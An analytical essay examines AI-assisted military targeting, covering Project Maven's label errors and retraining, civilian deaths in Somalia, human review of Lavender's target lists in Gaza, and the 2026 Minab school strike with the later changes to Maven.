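### Correct labels and wrong strikes

A wrong label can kill someone only if people accept it and act on it. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. If soldiers reject most false detections, a model that is often wrong may cause few wrong strikes. But this depends on how carefully they check. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

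A correct label can also lead to a wrong strike. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson described an early case in which Microsoft found it too hard to teach a model detailed categories, so it used only two, people and vehicles. Experienced drone analysts can often tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, although the difference may be only three pixels. A model that labels everyone in a street "person" could score perfectly without helping anyone tell fighters from civilians.

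In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the Airwars analysis. A survivor, Barakat, later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

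If Barakat's account is true, the model labelled the vehicle correctly. Retraining it to detect vehicles more reliably would not have prevented the deaths, because the commander needed to know who was inside.

Better detection can still protect civilians. Just before one planned drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the Maven team later ran the same video through its software, the software detected him in less than a second. An accuracy score counts a missed shepherd and a rock labelled as a building as one error each, although missing the shepherd could lead to his death and mislabelling the rock might only waste an analyst's time. A military that wanted retraining to reduce wrong strikes would have to separately measure the errors that lead to them.

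### Errors in users' corrections

The Maven Smart System lets people confirm or reject the models' labels. These corrections provide training data with little extra work, but they include the users' mistakes. Suppose analysts review 1,000 detections, 100 of which are wrong, and reject 60 of the wrong ones. If engineers treat every detection the analysts didn't reject as confirmed, 40 wrong labels enter the next training set as correct examples.

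The 40 errors that trained analysts accepted are probably the most convincing ones, and training on them makes the next version of the model more likely to repeat them. If the same analysts also label the test images, some of the same errors will count as correct, and measured accuracy can rise even if true accuracy does not.

Analysts' corrections also tend to miss objects that the model failed to detect. An analyst can reject a wrong box with one click, but nothing prompts them to mark an object that has no box. The students in Skitka's study likewise missed many of the events that their automated aid did not announce. CSIS does not describe how engineers use analysts' decisions in retraining, so these are known risks of the method, not documented failures of Maven.

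The results of strikes would be better training data than clicks on a screen, if the military recorded them correctly. On April 1, 2018, a US strike near El Buur in Somalia hit a vehicle, and US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later the command admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, The Intercept (2019) reported. No public evidence links Maven to this strike, but anyone who retrained a model on the official record during that year would have labeled the strike a success.

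Someone who visits the site or talks to survivors can check such records independently. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told The Intercept in 2019 that, as far as the group could tell, Africa Command did not investigate on the ground. None of the 150 people Amnesty interviewed had spoken to a Somali or American official about the attacks.

### Updates that break users' habits

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how an update that makes a model more accurate can make its users' decisions less accurate. People who work with a model learn where it tends to fail and check it there. If an update moves the failures, people keep checking the old places.

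Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* describes an experiment in which participants worked on a simulated assembly line with an AI that gave recommendations. They had to learn when to rely on it and when to override it. At round 75, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. The person and AI together performed worse after the update if the new AI made mistakes on cases the old one had got right, but they benefited from its greater accuracy if it avoided such mistakes.

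The earlier example of a system that recognises 98% of vehicles in open desert and 70% in a town shows how this could work in targeting. Suppose the system labels 500 vehicles in each place, and analysts have learned to accept the desert labels and check every town label. For simplicity, assume their checks catch every error. Engineers then retrain the model.

| | Errors in the desert | Errors in the town | Total errors | Errors that get past the analysts |
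|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model (98% and 70% correct) | 10 | 150 | 160 | 10 |
| New model (94% and 90% correct) | 30 | 50 | 80 | 30 |

The new model makes half as many errors, but three times as many get through because the analysts still accept every desert label.

Bansal and colleagues' basic measure of an update's compatibility is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. If the old model was right on 90 cases out of 100 and the new one is right on 85 of those 90, compatibility is about 94%. If the new model also gets the other ten cases right, it is more accurate overall, with 95 correct answers.

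Ordinary training aims only to minimise error, and on data from three high-stakes fields it did not produce compatible updates. The researchers therefore added a penalty for new errors. In simplified form, training minimises L + λD, where L is the usual measure of error, D measures error on cases that the old model got right, and λ sets how heavily those cases count. In their tests, compatibility could improve a good deal before accuracy fell much. The penalty would not help if the old model's successes were in the desert and the army had moved to the snow, where users' old habits would no longer be a good guide anyway.

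Playing an assembly-line game is very different from working in a command post. The game's participants made many decisions in a row and could learn the AI's weaknesses, but an analyst who seldom finds out what was in a building may have no accurate understanding of those weaknesses that an update could disrupt. Where analysts do have that understanding, retraining a model may require retraining its operators. Hawley reported the same about design changes to Patriot. Retraining operators is hard when a company delivers a new model overnight, as happened during the war in Ukraine.

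### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of Maven argue that more accurate recognition protects civilians. On November 18, 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, which found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The website Bot Mutiny lists the main figures in its summary of the article. The last row of the table gives the deaths per strike.

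| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

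The change in risk per strike is also uncertain because the counts are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in four even if the risk had not changed.

Looser rules are a strong alternative explanation. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Retired general Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically." The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

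The timing fits this explanation. Airwars counted 19 strikes in 2016, the most in any year until then, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the US military. If that count is comparable with the later one, about 45 of the 64 strikes before Maven took place in 2017, so the pace had more than doubled before the first model arrived. The new rules also covered about nine months of the "before" period, so the before-and-after comparison understates their effect.

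Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that much of the information on strikes before 2019 came originally from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Some of the change could therefore reflect different ways of recording strikes. The special operators also disconnected Maven soon after it arrived, so it cannot have had much influence on anyone's decisions for part of the "after" period.

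Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from so few known cases. The analysis therefore does not show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, or rule out that the models made individual strikes safer while the looser rules made them more dangerous. But supporters still need evidence for their claim, and a threefold rise in recorded deaths does not support it.

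Maven could also have contributed to the deaths without making any strike less accurate. Its purpose was to find more targets faster. If retraining reduces civilian deaths per strike by a quarter but the military carries out twice as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. A test of whether retraining makes a system safer has to measure both deaths per strike and total deaths.

It also has to compare strikes that used the models with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. In March 2026, a US military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Without records of AI use in each strike, outsiders cannot make the comparison, and engineers cannot trace a wrong strike to the model version that helped cause it.

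## Human review of Lavender's target lists in Gaza

The most detailed public account of people checking an AI system's targets is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article about a program that helped the Israeli military decide whom to kill in Gaza. Published in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, it relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their account. Many later articles, including *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), repeat the account, but this repetition does not corroborate it.

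### How Lavender rates people

Lavender reportedly scores almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Engineers give the program data on known militants, and it looks for people who resemble them.

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and concluded that it described either Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The tool uses positive-unlabeled learning, in which some people in the training data are labeled "militant" and everyone else is unlabeled, so the data include no confirmed civilians. To find out how often the tool flags civilians, someone has to investigate a sample of the people it picks.

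In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit, listed signs that such a program might use, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Many civilians also change phones or addresses often once a war forces them from their homes, so a model trained before the war may become less accurate, as Maven's models did in snow.

Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explained in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that officers choose a threshold score, and everyone above it becomes a possible target. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerts officers when the person enters a particular place, often the family home. An officer still has to approve the strike, so there is a human in the loop.

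### From investigation to approval

Dwoskin (2024) reports in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation, that before the war analysts needed at least two independent sources for each target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. This process was manageable while the military was looking for a few dozen senior commanders.

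On October 7, 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. The same day, the Israeli military authorised strikes on even the lowest-ranking militants. Within days, the air force had used up much of its list of vetted targets, according to the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts an Israeli newspaper's report of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets.

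Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that 90% of these people were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why Lavender had selected someone or examining the raw intelligence. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people.

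The officers said that for junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. A senior officer whom the article calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, often just long enough to hear whether a voice was male, and reviewed dozens a day. B. described having "zero added value as a human." Officers separately estimated how many civilians a strike would kill.

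B. said that reviewers checked more carefully at first and stopped once the machine seemed to be right most of the time. B. also trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago." Trust in Lavender therefore grew as human control over it shrank, contrary to the usual claim that more human control makes military AI more trusted.

### How many errors could pass

Approving a target is different from testing whether that person is a fighter. A useful test must be able to give a different result when the machine is wrong. The voice check tested only whether the person was male, so it could catch an error only if the wrongly listed person was a woman, for instance because a militant had given his phone to his wife. A male civil defence worker passed it as easily as a fighter did. The share of errors it caught could therefore be no higher than the share of wrongly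 listed people who were women.

If 10% of the 37,000 people were wrongly listed, there were 3,700 errors. The table shows how many of these would pass review, assuming that reviewers always recognised a woman's voice and never rejected a man.

| Share of errors that were women | Errors caught | Errors passed | Share of approved targets that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |
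| 20% | 740 | 2,960 | 8.2% |
| 5% | 185 | 3,515 | 9.5% |
| None | 0 | 3,700 | 10% |

Lavender flagged people for resembling known militants, who were all men. The first row is therefore unrealistic, because it assumes that the wrong targets were a random sample of the population. The officers said Lavender wrongly flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. B. said most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The lower rows are more realistic, and in them about 3,000 or more of the 3,700 errors would have passed the check. If the staff had already removed women before measuring the 90% accuracy rate, the check caught none of the 3,700 errors.

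The 3,700 figure is uncertain. With a sample of 300 people, chance alone could put the true error rate between about 7% and 14%, or 2,600 to 5,200 people. A bigger problem is that the sample was taken at one threshold, and its error rate does not apply when the threshold is lowered. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that at times the program "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel."

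Because Gaza has far more civilians than fighters, a small increase in the share of civilians wrongly flagged would add thousands of people to the list. Wrongly listing 3,700 people means flagging about one in every 600 residents who do not belong to an armed group. If a lower threshold raised that to one in 200, the list would wrongly include about 11,000 people.

The 90% figure also depends on who counted as a militant. One source said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that the people who trained Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the staff who checked the sample used it just as loosely, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants.

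None of these figures measures how many people were killed by mistake. The military did not strike everyone on the list, and no public record shows which wrongly listed people it attacked.

### Checks that test the fact in doubt

Some Israeli units used stronger checks. Kingsley reports that some officers confirmed someone as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. In other cases, according to The Washington Post, soldiers compared photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the people were still active members.

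| Check | Question it answers | Mistake it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Male voice on the phone | Is the user a man? | A civilian man has the phone |
| Matching photograph | Is this the person in the database? | The database is wrong or out of date |
| Overheard talk of a military role | Is this person a fighter? | The listener misunderstands the conversation |
| New location check just before the strike | Is the target still there? | The person was never a fighter |

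A target can pass the first three checks but leave before the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a man who changed money for Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

More time would have helped with the better checks but not with the voice check, since a reviewer who listens for an hour to decide whether a speaker is male learns nothing more about whether he fights. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's "target factory" early in the war, according to the Post. Investigating 37,000 people for an hour each would have taken each soldier about ten 12-hour shifts. The soldiers also had other targets to handle, and some of the information would have gone out of date, but they could have done real investigations if commanders had accepted a slower campaign.

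One intelligence source defended the lack of closer review. He told Abraham that an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that the military had to live with the machine's margin of error. His reasoning implies that the review was not meant to catch most errors.

### The military's reply and later reporting

Israel's military, the IDF, denied in a statement to *The Guardian* that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people cleared for attack. It added that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

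The Israeli military's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, which described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists." Its description of Lavender as a database has more support. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times that Lavender was one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, but three people told the Post that it scored individuals. Officers may have used the name for both the list and the program that helped to fill it.

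The military may also have required an independent examination that not everyone carried out. At least eight officers told the Times that verification varied from unit to unit. Three said that in some units, being listed in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

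In a footnote to their 2026 paper, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect," and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite Dwoskin's investigation, which only partly supports these claims.

Dwoskin found that vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings, took between three minutes and five hours. But Dwoskin also reports that the military went from requiring two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction to requiring one. In some cases, according to the article, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction at all, and at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. B.'s 20-second review was probably not the norm everywhere, but the Post's sources independently describe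 the same practice of checking only that the target was male.

Kahn and colleagues' argument about commanders is better supported. If the officers' account is right, the reviewers knew that about one target in ten was wrong and the rules allowed them to go ahead, so they were not fooled in the way that participants in automation-bias experiments are. Training them to be more sceptical of the machine would have changed little unless commanders had also required better evidence and given them time to find it.

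Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. The order of October 7 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, and the military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement. Suppose officers approve 100 strikes on homes, each killing the target and ten bystanders, and ten of the targets are civilians listed by mistake. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect identity check would cancel ten strikes and spare 110 civilians, but the other 900 would still die. Under the Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement, those 900 deaths might not count as errors, because commanders had judged them acceptable in advance.

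### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The Israeli military and its critics agree that software helped find targets on a large scale and that official procedure required a person to approve each one. They disagree about how often that person did more than approve the target, and no public document gives the error rate before and after review. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems.

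The 2026 documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage, adds testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and also draws on earlier reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The film has four times as many witnesses as the 2024 article, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because Yuval Abraham, who wrote that article, made the film with Rachel Szor.

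In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported on a leaked Israeli intelligence database that named 47,653 suspected militants. In May 2025, the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry counted 53,000 deaths. The other 83% of the dead were not on the list of dead militants. The military did not dispute the figures at first, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why.

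The 83% includes bystanders, people killed by ground troops, and militants the army never identified by name, so it does not measure Lavender's error rate. The list of names could be more useful. Intelligence sources said it came from the armed groups' own documents, although the journalists could not verify this. If so, investigators could compare the people Lavender flagged with a list that does not depend on phone habits. Many missing names would suggest that the 90% figure was too high, although a missing name would not prove that someone was a civilian.

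Investigators could measure the effect of the human check by taking people with similar Lavender scores and comparing units that accepted a listing as proof with units that waited to hear a target discuss his military role. They would need to know how many people the stricter units rejected and who died in both groups' strikes. Identifying the dead would be difficult because, according to 11 officers who spoke to the Times, the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths even when it reviewed a strike.

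## The Minab school strike and the changes to Maven

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles were almost certainly American. Analysts had recorded the site as a military facility years earlier, and nobody corrected the record when it became a school. An algorithm does not seem to have picked out the school as a target, unlike the people on Lavender's lists in Gaza. The dispute is about whether the people who reviewed targets, or the software they used, should have caught the mistake. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs the American campaign, later changed both.

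### From a database to a strike

The Maven Smart System's role in a strike depends on whether the target moves. For a moving target, an analyst accepts or rejects the labels that image-recognition models put on live drone or satellite video. The software then ranks the aircraft and missiles that could attack the target by time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen, according to CSIS. Staff used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand.

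The Minab strike hit a fixed site. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders say it would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance, probably from a list that the United States has compiled over decades. The official record of such places is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on information entered by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

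The table combines these accounts into the usual path of a deliberate target.

| Step | What happens | Mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Analysts record what a site is | A change of use, if someone notices it and updates the entry |
| Target list | CENTCOM officers choose sites and set coordinates, and military lawyers examine the list | A protected site that the database describes correctly |
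| Target vetting (optional) | Staff check the intelligence behind an entry | An outdated or mistaken entry |
| Planning in Maven | Software combines data about the site and ranks the weapons that could hit it | Problems of range, timing or fuel |
| Final review | People look over each target 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Anything odd in the information they have |
| Decision | A commander orders the strike | A doubt that somebody has already raised |

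Most of these steps rely on the database entry without checking it. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will correctly conclude from that information that the military may legally attack it. In the final review, someone can ask for image software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but only after noticing an anomaly.

Target vetting is the only step meant solely for questioning the entry, and commanders do not have to use it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

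Accounts of how much of the target selection Maven did are hard to reconcile. Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which reads and summarises documents. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify its top-priority targets. All three accounts could be true if the software mainly sorted and ranked places that people had put in the databases long before. It could then move a wrong entry up the list without having created it.

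### How a school stayed in the database

Much of the public detail about Minab comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in a partisan newsletter, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the reported findings.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound belonging to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). By 2017, the school apparently had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

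In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Los Angeles Times found that staff had reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. MIDB's planned replacement, MARS, would automate more of the work, but it is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

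The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, but a picture from early 2019 should already have shown the playground. If the reported dates are right, the imagery was recent enough to reveal the school, and people either did not look at it closely or did not recognise what they saw. A newer picture would have helped only if someone had compared it with an older one or asked what the building was for. The school could also be identified without satellite imagery, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

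At about 10:45 a.m. local time, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school in Minab and its grounds. Rescuers pulled a few surviving children from the rubble of the prayer room. CENTCOM officers had set the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry who were cited in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Officials could not yet explain why nobody had double-checked the data.

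Estimates of the death toll range from 155 to about 180. Iranian authorities have given figures from 155 to more than 175, according to Hudson in Foreign Policy in Focus. An NPR report on Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 in March, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, gives the most detailed breakdown: at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. Bloomberg's later investigation counted at least 123 children among the dead.

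### Official statements and unofficial findings

The Pentagon has told the public very little. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. But President Trump publicly suggested that Iran was to blame. By March 12, the military had opened a formal investigation. An unnamed American official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had already found the United States at fault.

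On May 19, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told a House committee that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). He also said the investigation, led by an officer from outside his command, was nearly over. Egypt Independent reported that, according to lawmakers, this officer had submitted a first version of the report in April and CENTCOM had held it since. In early July, an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the administration had not formally released any findings or directly accepted blame. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described growing pressure from Congress later that month. By late September, Cooper had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack,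 but the report was still secret.

Cooper's description of the site fits the reports of outdated data better than it first appears to. If the school stood beside a working missile base, a reviewer who checked only whether the compound was still active would have found that it was and approved the target.

The reports about old data, staff cuts and Maven all come from unnamed officials or people briefed on the inquiry. The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg all reported that the military had relied on outdated information, as did Ali and Stewart (2026) in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. Some of these journalists may have spoken to the same people, but the satellite pictures and business listings independently support their reports of outdated information. The sources agree less about the role of AI. Officials told The New York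 Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources named overreliance on AI as one of several contributing factors.

### People, software or both

The argument for blaming people is that they made the original mistake and then repeatedly failed to catch it. Albergotti went further in March, arguing that AI would probably not have made this error because software can take in far more information than human analysts. A closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

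An older case also shows that this kind of error can happen without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that planners had located their intended target by a flawed method. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. Several reviews missed the error because they relied on those databases, much as the reviews of Minab did 27 years later.

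But Albergotti compares human reviewers with a tool the military could have had. The military already had Maven on February 28, and Maven gave no warning. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, some CENTCOM personnel had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

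If both accounts are accurate, CENTCOM staff were relying on a check that did not exist. This is an error of omission, but it differs from the laboratory cases because the aid in Skitka's study did monitor the instruments and sometimes missed something. Asking staff what Maven checked might have revealed the problem, whereas a questionnaire about how much they trusted it would not have. Part of the remedy is therefore simple retraining that tells operators exactly which mistakes the software does not check for.

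Speed made the missing check more dangerous. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but planners had prepared many of the targets in advance, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on Minab. Still, Bloomberg's sources said that an order for an extensive assault in late February left much less time than usual to finalise targets. With Maven's help, staff did in minutes work that had once taken hours.

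According to CSIS, 1,000 targets a day is ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. As in Somalia, more strikes mean more risk even if each one is as accurate as before. If one in every 1,000 targets is really a civilian building, a day's strikes have about a 10% chance of hitting at least one such building with 100 targets and a 63% chance with 1,000.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials similarly thought that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that militaries mainly use these systems to produce as many valuable targets as possible.

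Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, puts the responsibility on commanders. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a dying career field, neglected during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He also warned Albergotti that people might depend too much on the software and cut short their own checks.

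The evidence of human error is strong because outsiders can check much of it. The evidence that people relied too much on Maven is weaker, since it depends on unnamed sources describing a report that nobody outside the government has seen. Even if those sources are right, a slower process with the same disconnected databases could have led to the same strike.

### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

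The Pentagon had also removed people whose job was to prevent such strikes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to dismantle most of its civilian-harm units, and their staff fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to Erfan's summary. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, as *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) also reported. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Wes Bryant, an Air Force veteran who lost his job at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in the cuts, told ProPublica that there was now "zero accountability" (republished by Newswav).

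Nobody can know whether the full CENTCOM team would have found the school. If ten people had worked 12-hour days for the last 48 hours before the war, they would have had roughly 14 minutes for each of the first 1,000 targets, while one person would have had less than a minute and a half. Fourteen minutes is enough to search a public map for a school but not to investigate a doubtful result, so the team might have found the school if the map showed it clearly.

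Such a team could more realistically check the target list before a war. At half an hour per target, ten people working normal hours could check 13,000 targets in about four months, while one person would need more than three years. The team's check would also be independent if it started from lists of schools and hospitals rather than the military's own database.

Afghanistan offers some evidence that this sort of work reduces harm. In 2008, the NATO-led force there created a cell to track civilian casualties, and in 2009 its commander sharply restricted air strikes on homes. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. The number of American troops roughly tripled over the same period, so less fighting does not explain the fall. These figures don't show how much of the fall was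 due to the cell and how much to the new rules, which may have mattered more. The cell showed commanders how their forces were killing civilians, but commanders still had to act on that information.

Cutting these teams also makes errors harder to count. Spreading Justice's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut* reports that Cooper, at a Senate hearing, declined to estimate how many civilians the war had killed or injured and referred to "the one incident that we've had after more than 13,000 strikes". The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a monitoring group, estimates that at least 1,700 Iranian civilians have died in the war. Some may have died in Israeli strikes, or in American strikes on valid targets where commanders had accepted the risk to bystanders. But a one-person civilian-harm team has little chance of finding out how many of the deaths outside that one incident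 resulted from errors.

### The changes after the strike

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike. The table lists the main ones, as summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

| Change | Type | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven reassesses the intelligence behind a target | Software | Reviewers accepted the database entry | Maven may be rechecking the same outdated records |
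| Maven flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian | Software that prompts a human check | Nobody acted on the walls, entrances and playground | False alarms, and civilian buildings with no visible sign of their use |
| Analysts get more open-source information | New data for a human check | Public listings showed the school, but the target database did not | Public information that is missing, wrong or faked |
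| Staff review and refresh planned targets more strictly | Human check | Earlier reviews left the entry unchanged | Whether reviewers have enough time and use different evidence |

The summary does not describe any of these changes as model retraining. Engineers may have trained new models to judge whether a building is civilian, but better image recognition alone would not have delivered the analyst's 2019 note. The summary also does not mention retraining operators, although some had misunderstood what Maven did.

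Palantir described the reassessment as a search for facts that would disqualify a target and for inaccuracies that human reviewers had missed. Its usefulness depends on which records Maven can search. The most valuable record at Minab was the analyst's note, which was stored in a tool that was not connected to the target database. If that tool is still unconnected, the software could miss a similar note even after rereading every file available to it. Having a language model reread the old database entry would be even less useful, because the entry was internally consistent even though it was wrong.

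Flags can help even when most of them are false. Suppose that 13 of 13,000 planned targets are really civilian sites, and that Maven flags 12 of them along with 5% of the valid targets. It would raise 661 flags, and only about one in 55 would be correct. But analysts could spend about 20 times as long on each flagged target as they could if they had to check all 13,000. After dozens of false flags in a row, though, they might start dismissing them after a few seconds, which is reportedly all the time officers spent on some of Lavender's targets.

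Open-source data is the most promising change because it can provide an independent check. A business directory and an old military database are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Open-source data would be less useful in a remote area with few online records, or during an internet shutdown. An enemy could also list a weapons depot as a school if it learned that the listing would protect the building. Analysts would therefore have to treat a public record as a reason to investigate, which takes time.

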